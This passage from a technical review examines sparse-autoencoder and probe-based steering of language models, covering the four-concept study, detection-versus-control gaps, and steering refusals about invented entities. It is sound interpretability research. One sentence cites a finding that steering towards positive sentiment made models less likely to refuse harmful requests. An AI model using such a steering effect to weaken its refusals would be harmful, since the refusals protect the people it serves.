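| GPT-2 | 0.139 | 0.729 | 0.278 | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.092 | 0.084 | 0.184 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.275 | 0.243 | 0.500 | Yes |

The second GPT-2 autoencoder was excluded because it left almost three-quarters of the variance unexplained. For the other three models, the latents with the largest probe coefficients were selected from those that fired at the final token on at least 10 per cent of the prompts.

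The gap remained in all three models and with both dictionaries. The median attribution was less than 1 per cent of the probe coefficient, and the two had opposite signs for 30 to 42 per cent of the latents. This suggests that the error comes from the probe, because the two experiments used different dictionaries but the same probing method.

However, Guo and colleagues set lenient criteria for success, requiring a median ratio of at most 10 per cent and opposite signs for at least 15 per cent of latents. Sampling noise alone could have met both criteria. In their simulation of a similar selection from the first dictionaries, it gave median ratios of 1.0 to 1.6 per cent in these three models and opposite signs about 48 per cent of the time. The observed ratios were lower, at no more than 0.95 per cent, but the simulation didn't cover the second dictionaries. The better evidence is that the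 results hardly changed between the first and second dictionaries.

As a third criterion, Guo and colleagues expected the edit-gradient covariance in ablations to outweigh the product of the average edit and average gradient for at least 10 per cent of the latents. The criterion failed in the two Gemma models, where the covariance was larger for only 3 to 4 per cent of latents with either dictionary. Among latents that their statistical test had selected from the first dictionaries, the figures were 34 and 39 per cent. The share therefore depended heavily on the selection rule and hardly at all on the dictionary.

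The same design would work for a failed attempt to steer sentiment. If the same selection rule finds a good latent in a second autoencoder, the first autoencoder's basis is the most likely cause of the failure, although a better rule might still have found a good latent in the first one. If the rule fails in both, the rule is the more likely cause. But two autoencoders trained by the same method may share a flaw, so the second should ideally be of a different type.

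### Ninety autoencoders

Wang and colleagues tested whether picking the autoencoder whose latents are easiest to interpret improves steering, in the same study that proposed their own selection rule. They trained 90 autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, covering five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each sampled latent and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate that latent. They scored steering with AxBench.

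The autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores were only weakly related. Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.298 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders steers better about 65 per cent of the time.

The relationship also depended on how many latents were active per token. With about 50 active, τ was 0.54, but with about 520 it was −0.22, not clearly different from zero. Each figure comes from only 15 autoencoders.

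Wang and colleagues add that the relationship disappears once one selects good latents for steering, but their results don't quite support this. Their reported τ of −0.07 compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection. An autoencoder that starts with a low score can have a large percentage gain and still steer worse than the others, so the more interpretable autoencoders might still steer better after selection.

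Selecting latents with their rule raised the average steering scores for the three models from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40, although their way of choosing latents probably inflates the higher scores somewhat. An autoencoder that looks like a bad basis under one selection rule may therefore look much better under another.

Wang and colleagues tested each autoencoder on 100 concepts taken from its own latents, so the study can't show which autoencoder would be best for a particular concept. One may have scored higher because its concepts were easier to steer towards. Someone looking for a better basis for sentiment would have to steer towards sentiment with every candidate autoencoder and count those with no suitable latent as failures.

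## A four-concept experiment that blamed the features

Mueller and colleagues checked their scoring probes before blaming the features, which few steering studies do. The sentiment experiment described earlier is part of this study, which they released in December 2025 and published in revised form in July 2026. In both versions, they report that steering with one latent often changes several concepts, and that the features are a more likely cause than the probes.

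### Four concepts with known labels

The grammar gives every sentence a voice (active or passive), a tense (past or present), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (science, news, fantasy or other), so the four concepts have eleven possible values in total. For example, a positive news sentence might have "the successful team" as its subject, and a negative fantasy sentence might have "the evil sorcerer".

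Such phrases express domain and sentiment in the same words. An autoencoder could represent the sentences with fewer latents by using one for "the successful team", which would respond to both news and positive sentiment. Mixed latents may therefore be more common here than in autoencoders trained on ordinary text. Mueller and colleagues caution that their sentences are far less varied than the text that autoencoders are normally trained on.

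The experiment tested whether an autoencoder can separate concepts that usually occur together. It varied the correlation ρ between the science domain and positive sentiment in the autoencoder's training sentences, using six levels from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (always together). A second round of the same tests used the past tense and the passive voice as the correlated pair.

They trained four types of autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B:

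- ReLU autoencoders are the basic type, in which any latent with a positive input is active.
- Top-K autoencoders keep the 128 most active latents and set the rest to zero.
- SpADE autoencoders activate latents according to how close the activation is to a learned reference point for each one.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) are the difference-trained type described earlier, which Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues introduced in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (2025).

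The first three types read the middle layer of each model. The SSAEs read the final layer, where their theory suggests that concepts are easiest to identify. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the types harder to compare, but the first three had done worse at the final layer in pilot tests.

The ReLU autoencoders were hardly sparse. In Pythia-70M, 41 to 46 per cent of their latents were active at a time, compared with 2.4 per cent for Top-K. In Gemma-2-2B, about 50 per cent were active, compared with 0.6 per cent for Top-K. Poor steering with a ReLU latent might therefore reflect how these particular autoencoders were trained.

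### Measuring how latents track concepts

Before steering, the group measured how closely the latents matched the labels. For each value, such as "positive", they found the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with the label in the training sentences. They then measured the same latent's correlation in test sentences where all four concepts varied independently. The average over all concepts is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

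Test sentences in which the concepts are independent reveal latents that track the wrong concept. Suppose science and positive sentiment have a correlation of 0.9 in the training sentences, and one latent tracks science perfectly. That latent also has a correlation of 0.9 with positive sentiment in training, so it might well be chosen for "positive", but the correlation falls to 0 in the test sentences.

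Linear probes, which learn from the labels, had by far the highest MCC, although their score dropped sharply when ρ reached 0.9. Top-K autoencoders and SSAEs did best among the autoencoders trained on the grammar.

Four more scores describe how the concepts are distributed over the latents. The first two use a table of importances, M, where M_ij is how much latent i contributes to a probe's prediction of concept j.

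**Disentanglement** measures whether each latent matters for only one concept. Dividing a latent's importances by their total gives its shares P_ij, and the score is 1 minus the entropy of those shares:

D_i = 1 − H(P_i1, P_i2, …)

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, from 0 (all on one concept) to 1 (equal for all). With four concepts, a latent with 90 per cent of its importance for sentiment and 10 per cent for domain scores 0.77.

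**Completeness** applies the same formula to each concept's shares across the latents, so it is high when one latent accounts for most of the concept. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, a concept spread equally over ten of them scores 0.75, so a concept can score fairly high even when no single latent represents it.

**Informativeness** is the accuracy of a probe that reads all the latents. **Explicitness** is high when a very simple probe does as well as a more complex one.

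Mueller and colleagues found that most latents were sensitive to only one concept, but that each concept was spread over many latents. To estimate how many, they trained probes that could read only k latents. For every type of autoencoder except ReLU, the correlation with the labels began to level off at about ten latents. For the ReLU autoencoders, it showed no sign of levelling off between 10 and 50.

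The first half of that finding is less certain than the second. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026), which shares three authors with the four-concept study, tested the same kinds of score on artificial representations with a known structure. In one representation, the units were linear mixtures of the concepts. Its disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many units as concepts to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the units were still mixtures.

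The autoencoders had far more than ten latents per concept. The Top-K autoencoder for Pythia-70M had roughly 5,000 latents in total (128 active latents made up 2.4 per cent), so a high disentanglement score is weak evidence that its latents were pure. If they were already mixed before steering, the interference during steering is less surprising, and more of the failure should be attributed to the features.

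The MCC can also be too low. When Joshi, Saulus and colleagues increased the number of units each concept was spread over from two to ten, the MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, even though the units together still determined the concept exactly. A low MCC may therefore mean that a concept is split across units rather than missing. They also found that the MCC can reach 0.83 for pure noise when there are half as many units as samples. This problem hardly affects the four-concept study, which used hundreds of thousands of sentences and tested each chosen latent on new ones.

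### Steering one concept and scoring the others

For the steering tests, Mueller and colleagues chose one latent for each value and made the edit described earlier, at five times the latent's maximum. They then read the final layer with one probe per concept, each trained only on sentences in which the concepts were independent. The sentiment probe, for example, gives a probability for each of the three sentiments.

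The experiment steers with each of the eleven latents in turn and reads all eleven values each time, producing a grid of effects. If the concepts were perfectly separable, steering with the latent for "positive" would raise positive sentiment, lower neutral and negative sentiment, and leave voice, tense and domain unchanged.

Two scores summarise the grid. Feature selectivity compares a latent's effect on its own value with its effects on other concepts:

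selectivity of latent i = |Δ log p(value i)| / Σ_j |Δ log p(value j)|

Here Δ is the change caused by steering with latent i, and j runs over the values of the other concepts. For positive sentiment, there are eight such values: two voices, two tenses and four domains. If steering changes the log-probability of "positive" by 2.0 and each of the other eight by 0.5, the selectivity is 2.0 / (8 × 0.5) = 0.5.

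Concept independence asks whether other latents also move the concept:

independence of value i = |Δ log p(value i) from latent i| / Σ_j |Δ log p(value i) from latent j|

If the latent for "positive" changes positive sentiment by 2.0, and each of the eight latents chosen for other concepts changes it by 0.5, the independence score is also 0.5. Neither score has a maximum of 1.

The December 2025 version gives these averages, with the best individual score in brackets:

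| Autoencoder | ρ | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Independence, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.21 (0.47) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.21 (0.75) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.36 (1.00) | 0.33 (0.76) |
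| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.22 (0.29) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.42 (1.41) | 0.21 (0.51) |

As a baseline, an edit that changed all the values equally would have a selectivity of 1/8 for a sentiment, 1/7 for a domain and 1/9 for a voice or tense, or about 0.13 on average. Eleven of the twelve average selectivities are between 0.25 and 0.33, so the typical unwanted effect was roughly 40 to 50 per cent as large as the intended one. For the best latent in Gemma-2-2B, with a selectivity of 1.21, it was about 10 per cent as large.

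A single latent that scored 2.74 raises the one high average to 0.62. The other ten latents average about 0.41.

The choice of scale also affects the scores. A probability can't exceed 1, so a successful edit can raise the target's log-probability only so far, while the log-probabilities of other values can keep falling. Suppose an edit raises the probability of positive sentiment from 1/3 to 0.99 and changes the tense probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), with no other effects. On the log-probability scale, the target changes by 1.09 and the two tenses by a total of 2.20, so the selectivity is 0.50. On the log-odds scale, which Mueller and colleagues used for their grids, the changes are 5.29 and 4.39, so the same edit would score 1.20. Some of the low selectivity may therefore come from strong edits that push the target's probability close to 1.

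### Effects that add up

The group also steered with two latents at once, one for the concept being measured and one for an unrelated concept, and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. If steering with "positive" alone raises the sentiment logit by 4 and steering with "science" alone raises it by 1, the predicted increase for both together is 5.

The predictions were almost perfect. Of the 24 R² values in the December 2025 version, 22 were between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 means an exact match. The other two, 0.93 and 0.94, were for ReLU autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B. So the latents interfered with each other's concepts in a predictable way.

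For the SSAEs, an R² of 1.00 is guaranteed, because the edit and the probe are both at the final layer and a linear probe's response to the sum of two vectors is the sum of its responses to each. For the other autoencoders, several layers of the model lie between the edit and the probe, so the result is evidence that those layers respond almost linearly.

R² can also hide small interactions when the main effect is large. If the measured shifts have a standard deviation of 5 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, R² is still 0.99, but an error of 0.5 might be as large as the whole effect of the unrelated latent.

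Mueller and colleagues originally took additivity as a sign that each latent acts on a separate part of the activation. But if later layers respond linearly, even two latents with the same decoder direction would have additive effects. The revised version defines the property more cautiously, as the absence of interactions between two latents.

### Choosing latents by gradient

Mueller and colleagues selected latents by gradient in the December 2025 version. In the revised version, they select them by correlation in the main experiments and report the gradient results in an appendix. They tried the gradient rule because Arad and colleagues had found that the latents that detect a concept rarely control it.

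For the gradient rule, they trained a probe at the final layer to recognise one value, such as "positive". They then ranked the latents by intervention attribution, defined here as a first-order estimate of how much the probe's logit would fall, on average, if a given latent were set to zero.

The latents chosen by gradient generally had much larger effects and slightly lower selectivity than those chosen by correlation. Their independence was also slightly lower, and their effects were still nearly additive. Correlation had therefore often selected weak latents, but replacing them with strong ones didn't reduce the interference.

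The larger effects result partly from the experiment's design. The probes used to select latents and the probes used to score them read the same layer and learn the same concepts, so a latent that shifts one probe's logit will usually shift the other's too, whether or not it changes the text. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the gradient rule favours large effects on the probe. The gradient also estimates the effect of switching a latent off, whereas the experiment sets it to five times its maximum. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predict steering effects poorly at about that strength.

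Neither rule accounts for side effects. A third rule could compute each latent's gradient for all eleven values and choose the latent with the best ratio of intended to unwanted effects. This would take only a few more backward passes per sentence. If this rule found selective latents in the same autoencoders, the interference would count as probe error, because the basis already contained good units.

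### The case for blaming the features

In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, steering appeared to change concepts it should have left alone. Either the latents were affecting those concepts, or the probes were detecting changes that hadn't happened. To test the probes, the researchers made the kind of accuracy matrix described earlier. Each probe was highly accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others, so they concluded that the interference was "more likely due to the featurization methods".

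Other results support blaming the features. Probes at the middle layer had near-perfect accuracy, so the model represents the four concepts in a form that a linear method can tell apart. The scoring probes are also unlikely to have learned confounded concepts, which would be the ordinary explanation, because the group removed the correlations from their training data.

But their results across autoencoders suggest that the features may not be the only cause. ReLU and Top-K autoencoders differed greatly in sparsity and in how much of the activation they reconstructed, yet their average selectivity was always between 0.25 and 0.32. If the interference came from flaws in a particular autoencoder, selectivity would probably vary more between them. The similar scores could mean that all the autoencoders had the same flaw, but they could also come from the one-latent edit, the scoring method or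 the model itself.

Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 didn't increase the interference either. If the autoencoder had merged science with positive sentiment, it should have become less selective. But the correlation affected only one pair of values, so an average over all eleven latents might not show the change. With ρ at 1, the merging was visible in the text, as in the "high-fidelity material" example.

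### What accurate probes leave open

A probe can be accurate on unsteered sentences even if a strong edit to another concept would shift its logit. Suppose the latent for positive sentiment never exceeds 10 in the training sentences, and each unit of it adds 0.04 to the tense probe's logit for "past". The latent then shifts the logit by at most 0.4 on natural text, so if the logits for real sentences are close to 6 or −6, the probe's accuracy is still perfect. Setting the latent to 50 shifts the logit by 2, and the experiment records a change in tense that may never appear in the text.

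Training on independent concepts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. It discourages the probe from relying on sentiment to the extent that sentiment is detectable in the training sentences. The decoder direction may also lie partly along directions in which those sentences hardly vary, and the data barely constrain the probe's weights there.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on probe accuracy. It reports that probes trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) tend to find directions that don't match the effects of interventions. Mueller and colleagues used software that applies such a penalty by default, so their probes may be less prone to this. *Pretty Linear Liars* also tests directions without unnaturally strong edits. In Llama-2-7B, it swaps the part of the activation along a proposed "birth year" direction between two prompts and checks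 whether the predicted decade moves towards the second prompt's. A similar swap between positive and neutral sentences would show how much interference remains when the sentiment latent takes only natural values.

If the strong edits are kept, the activations need checking as well as the probes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measures the natural variation in Gemma 3's activations at the same position across 3,000 trials. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.997 to 1.000, and the ratio of their lengths from 0.90 to 1.11. The paper's edits kept the length ratio between 0.91 and 1.10 and the cosine similarity above 0.99. That similarity bound is looser than the natural range, so it doesn't establish that the edits stayed within it. Mueller and colleagues don't report a comparable check for edits at five times the maximum.

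### One latent for a concept spread over ten

The study's results suggest that one latent is often too few. If detecting a concept well takes about ten latents, steering only one may change a narrow part of the concept along with whatever accompanies that part. For instance, the latent for "positive" might mainly represent praise for scientific findings, and steering with it would then also change the domain. Mueller and colleagues suggest that positive sentiment and science may need more than one dimension.

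The number of latents needed for detection isn't necessarily the number needed for steering. Still, evidence from the same model suggests that sets of the autoencoder's latents can steer sentiment at least about as well as two supervised directions. Liu, Wang and Zou judged that 38.5 per cent of the text Gemma-2-2B generated without steering had the target sentiment. Adding a difference in means raised this to 42.5 per cent, and adding a probe's direction raised it to 44.8 per cent. Sets of latents chosen by four statistical rules reached 44.4 to 50.0 per cent, with similar fluency. However, Liu, Wang and Zou didn't measure voice, tense or domain, so their sets may have been just as unselective as Mueller and colleagues' single latents.

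The additivity result implies that a small set of latents might change one concept without affecting the others. Unwanted effects that add up can also cancel, as in the earlier example of two mixed latents, and this could work for all four concepts. The voice and tense probes each have one independent difference between their logits, the sentiment probe has two and the domain probe has three, for a total of seven. Seven latents with sufficiently different effects would therefore be enough to change one value and cancel every effect on the other concepts. The combination may need negative amounts of some latents, and Mueller and colleagues tested only pairs. But if additivity holds for seven, the dictionary contains a small set that passes the study's test, and the failure isn't featurization error.

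### Mixing after the edited layer

Steering with a latent that represents only one concept can still affect others, because the rest of the model may connect them. If a model has learned that fantasy stories are usually in the past tense, steering it towards fantasy could make it more likely to write in the past tense. The decoder direction would represent only fantasy, and the scoring probe would correctly detect a change in tense.

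*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) finds that editing one latent can change a model's output along several directions, even when the effect is well structured. A researcher who steers along only one of these directions may therefore also change the probabilities of related words.

Concepts can also overlap within the activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that when the directions for two concepts aren't at right angles, moving along one also changes the other. It cites an earlier finding that steering towards positive sentiment made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Some overlap may come from the concepts themselves, since toxic text, for example, usually has negative sentiment. No featurizer could remove this overlap without changing what the concepts mean.

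Later layers can't explain the interference from SSAE edits, because those edits take place at the final layer, where the probes read them. Yet the SSAEs' average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in three of four cases. Their interference comes from the decoder directions, the overlap between concepts at that layer, or the probes. Mixing by later layers could still explain much of the interference for ReLU and Top-K latents, but the SSAE results show that similar scores can arise without it.

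### Runs that would decide

Four additions to the experiment would separate these explanations. They could use the same sentences, models and autoencoders.

**Random edits of equal length.** For each steered latent, the researcher would run the random-direction control described earlier and calculate the full grid of effects. The selectivity formula adds up absolute values, so random disturbances in either direction count as interference. If a random edit changes tense as much as the "positive" latent does, the change is probably a general effect of strong edits.

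One random vector wouldn't be enough as a control. *GEMS* (2026) used random vectors to steer towards groups of words in 18 conditions and found significant shifts in four. The share of cases in which the group's probability rose ranged from 10 to 76 per cent, and one seed shifted the output in the opposite direction to two others. The paper's real steering vectors consistently raised that probability, in 77 per cent of cases on average.

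*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) suggests a stricter version, in which the length of every edit is a fixed fraction of the activation's length. A direction for Paris should raise the probability of Paris-related words relative to Tokyo-related ones, a direction for Tokyo should do the opposite, and random directions should do neither. In the four-concept study, positive and negative sentiment could replace Paris and Tokyo.

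A parser can easily label voice and tense in the generated text, and a person or language model could judge sentiment and domain. If the probes show a change in tense but the text's tense stays the same, the scoring probe is wrong. If the text changes too, the interference is real, although its source could still be the latent or the model.

Mueller and colleagues published a few samples. Given the opening "Once upon a time,", unsteered Gemma-2-2B wrote about buying a box of pencils. Steering towards science with an autoencoder trained on uncorrelated concepts produced a story about a girl with congenital heart disease. With an autoencoder trained at ρ = 1, the story also described the girl as "brave", which may be a trace of positive sentiment. A proper test would need many continuations per latent, preferably from Gemma-2-2B, because Pythia-70M's repetitive text is hard to judge.

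To steer with several latents at once, the researcher would measure each latent's effects on one set of sentences, calculate the combination that cancels the unwanted ones, and test it on new sentences with new probes. The total edit should be as long as the one-latent edit it replaces, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results show. When they steered with three latents together, 88.9 per cent of answers to unrelated questions contained philosophical vocabulary. With one of those latents alone, no answers did at the same coefficient, but 55.6 per cent did when they doubled the coefficient to match the size of the joint edit. Comparing them only at the same coefficient would have greatly exaggerated the benefit of using three latents.

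As with rebuilt steering vectors, success with about ten latents would point to selection, and success only with hundreds would point to the basis.

The last run would steer at the same layer with a supervised direction, learned from labels. A difference in means is the simplest choice, but it isn't designed to leave other concepts unchanged. *Ravel* (2024) offers a more suitable method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), which trains a representation to satisfy several causal requirements at once, such as changing a city's country without changing its language. For sentiment, the training would reward changes in the output's sentiment and penalise changes in voice, tense and domain. The training should use the model's own next-word probabilities, since training on the scoring probes would be circular.

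Suppose the supervised direction has a selectivity of 1.5, confirmed in the text, while small combinations of latents stay close to 0.3. Steering can then change sentiment separately at that layer, but not through the autoencoder's latents, which is featurization error. If the supervised direction also scores about 0.3, replacing the autoencoder is unlikely to help, and the cause is more likely the model, the layer or how the experiment measures interference.

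## When detection is perfect and steering still fails

In some experiments, a probe separates two kinds of prompt perfectly, but no edit based on the same information changes the model's behaviour much. Such a failure is hard to attribute to probe error, because the probe is accurate, or to featurization error, because edits in several bases may have failed in the same way.

### Invented entities in Gemma 2

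In June 2026, Galeone and colleagues studied how Gemma 2-2B-it answers questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time. They used steering to try to make it refuse instead, for example by replying that it knows of no such country.

They compared 50 questions about invented entities with 50 matched questions about real ones, and found the difference almost everywhere they looked:

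| Detector | Performance |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, layer 5 onwards | AUROC 1.000 |
| One attention head, layer 9 | AUROC 1.000 |
| Uncertainty over the five likeliest next tokens, layer 25 | AUROC 0.913 |
| One neuron, layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| One SAE latent, layer 22 | Fired on 88% of invented entities and no real ones |
| Length of the name's input vector | 83% accuracy |

The last detector works before any layer has run, so part of its signal is that invented names contain unusual tokens. The attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. Galeone and colleagues take this as evidence that the head tracks how much the model has learned about an entity, but obscure names are also rarer in text, so the head could be tracking frequency instead.

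None of this helped much with steering. The difference in means separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. Amplifying the SAE latent up to 50 times left refusals unchanged and reduced the number of correct answers about real entities by two. Ablating the 500 neurons at layer 15 that best separated the groups had no effect.

A hand-picked direction did better. Each row of the model's output matrix is a vector that raises the logit of one token. Galeone and colleagues averaged the rows for five cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for five confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". This direction was also a near-perfect detector. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 cut fabrication from about 70 to 40 per cent and caused no refusals on 50 real questions.

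The output-format control described earlier makes it unlikely that a coding fault caused the failures. Neither the random directions in that test nor 10 directions built from irrelevant word pairs had any effect on format. Galeone and colleagues give no such comparison for refusals, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point fall in fabrication a push of the same size in an irrelevant direction would have produced.

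### Why two perfect detectors can be nearly orthogonal

The hand-picked detector and the difference in means have a cosine similarity of 0.11, so they are almost at right angles. This is possible because a detector can use any direction where the gap between the groups is larger than the spread within them, and there can be many such directions.

Suppose two entries of the activation both average 10 for invented entities and 0 for real ones, and always stay within 2 of those averages. Either entry alone is enough to separate the two groups, so the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both perfect detectors, even though their cosine is 0. If the later layers use only the second entry, steering along the first direction does nothing. An activation in Gemma 2-2B has 2,304 entries, so it could have many such detectors.

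### What the cosine of 0.12 can show

Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the output matrix by taking the vectors for four words such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracting those for four words such as "The" and "Yes". Its cosine was 0.12 with the hand-picked detector and −0.06 with the difference in means. Two random directions in a space with this many dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. The cosine with the detector ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models, and the group describes it as a stable signature of the gap between detecting and controlling.

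The word lists may explain much of that stability. Both directions add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", while "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. If the rows for different words were equally long and at right angles, this overlap alone would give

cosine = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) = 0.11

Real rows don't meet those conditions exactly, but the same lists were used for every model. Lists with no words in common would be a better test.

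Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine doesn't predict which behaviours a researcher can steer either. Format is easy to steer, yet a format detector computed from activations was also nearly orthogonal to the direction that controls format. The two seemed aligned only when the same vector was used for both detection and control. Llama-3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about invented entities without any steering, so similar geometry can accompany opposite behaviour.

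The controlling directions did differ in how well they worked as detectors. The format direction separated the two formats almost perfectly, whereas the refusal direction separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. These results cover only two behaviours, so further tests are needed to show whether the difference is general.

A cosine also leaves out the strength of the edit. At the strength of 15 that the group used, the hand-picked detector adds 15 × 0.12 = 1.8 units along the refusal direction. Rotating it 15 degrees towards refusal raises this to 5.6 units while keeping 97 per cent of the original direction. They tested the rotated version on 115 harder questions:

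| Questions | Desired response | No steering | Rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 obviously invented entities | Refusal | 40% | 73% |
| 30 plausible invented facts | Refusal | 13% | 60% |
| 25 well-known real facts | Correct answer | 100% | 100% |
| 20 obscure real facts | Correct answer | 100% | 95% |
| 10 real names that sound invented | Correct answer | 60% | 60% |

Steering clearly helped, but the rotation may not be the reason. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the model refused 60 per cent of questions without steering, 85 per cent with the unrotated direction and 90 per cent with the 15-degree rotation. The last two figures differ by one question. The harder test compared the rotated direction with no steering but left out the unrotated direction, which might have done as well.

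### A latent that did control refusals

An earlier SAE edit succeeded in the same model where this one failed. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with a single latent and made it refuse almost every question about unknown players, films, cities and songs. The same latent could also make it refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

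Ferrando and colleagues searched every layer for the latent that most consistently fired more often on unknown entities than on known ones across all four entity types. The best candidates were in the middle layers, with scores levelling off after about layer 9, whereas Galeone and colleagues amplified a latent at layer 22. The edits also differed. Ferrando and colleagues added a fixed amount of the latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. Galeone and colleagues multiplied their latent by 50, which has no effect where the latent is inactive.

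Layer 22 may also be too late for the latent to have its usual effect. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity latent reduces later heads' attention to the name, and those heads normally carry facts about the entity to the final token. Galeone and colleagues switched off attention from layer 17 to layer 25, and the model still answered 95 per cent of real questions correctly. Most of the facts had evidently reached the final token before layer 17, so the latent would have little left to block at layer 22.

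The two groups used different questions, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that the autoencoders for this model contained a useful latent. If so, the failure at layer 22 would be due to both probe error and a poor choice of location.

### Trivia, triage and arithmetic

Three other studies from 2026 report a similar gap, though the detection was not always as good as it seemed.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct wrong answers to 500 trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They added a difference-in-means vector at one layer, just before the first word of the answer. They tested six strengths in each model, for 42 settings in total, and steering never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

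Their probes were modest, with a best AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than the probes did. Correcting an answer is also more demanding than producing a refusal. If a model never learned who won a race, steering it towards correctness in general can't supply the name. Roy and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the direction was merely a correlate or the edit was badly calibrated. Without a positive control, a rate of exactly zero could also mean that the edits hardly affected the answers.

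In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied medical triage using 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of those 144 (45 per cent), while a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers call this a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

That subtraction mixes two measures, since an AUROC covers every possible threshold and the 45 per cent comes from only one. A better method of reading the model's replies raised the 45 per cent to 73. The probe could also have relied on the source of each case. A physician wrote half of the cases, and 66 per cent of those were hazards, compared with 6 per cent of the real patient messages in the other half. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of 0.83. Probes already reached 0.96 at the earliest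 layer, so much of the signal may come from vocabulary.

Basu and colleagues then tried several methods of correcting the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts. The others used Qwen, and one of these steered along the direction from the average activation for missed hazards to the average for detected ones.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
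|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| 20 SAE latents, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Missed-to-detected direction, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Missed-to-detected direction, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The missed-to-detected direction had some real effect at high strength, but at a strength of 1 it did no better than a random direction. However, these counts leave out the harmless cases. Steering that made the model raise the alarm more often about everything would produce the same pattern, so false alarms need to be counted too.

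The SAE result is weak evidence against autoencoders. The group trained theirs on only these 400 cases, or about 63,000 tokens for 16,384 latents. Editing the hazard latents changed no answers, and neither did editing random ones. The group suggests that later layers compensated for the edit. But the edit replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which should by itself have changed at least a few answers, so it would be worth checking that the edit reached the model.

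The third study is harder to explain away. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine six numbers into a target, writing out each step and backtracking from dead ends. Because the task is arithmetic, they could calculate exactly whether the target was still reachable at any point. From early in the working, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct. Their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end, when the written steps already reveal much of the outcome.

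They steered with probe weights, with differences in means, and with vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. In their main comparison on attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers. The difference in means that corrected 5 also made 4 correct answers wrong, and the optimised vector made 3 wrong. Steering all 22 heads with probe weights corrected 3 answers and made 7 wrong. Steering more often while the model worked through a problem changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

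The failure of the optimised vectors is the most informative result, because a poor probe can't explain it. A more likely explanation is that a fixed vector pushes the same way in every puzzle. For example, 10 × 50 is a good first step towards making 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, but other numbers need a different step. An activation can indicate whether the working is on track even if no single vector would put it there.

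### Failures that differ from prompt to prompt

If the right push depends on the prompt, an average success rate will hide several kinds of failure. Billa sorted the failed prompts in three sets of tasks by five measurements. One was the projection of the activation onto the steering direction. Another was perturbation sensitivity, the average change in the output logits per unit of a small random push. The failures fell into four groups:

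| Failure type | Share of failures | Typical measurements | Billa's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | Negative projection | The model lacks the knowledge |
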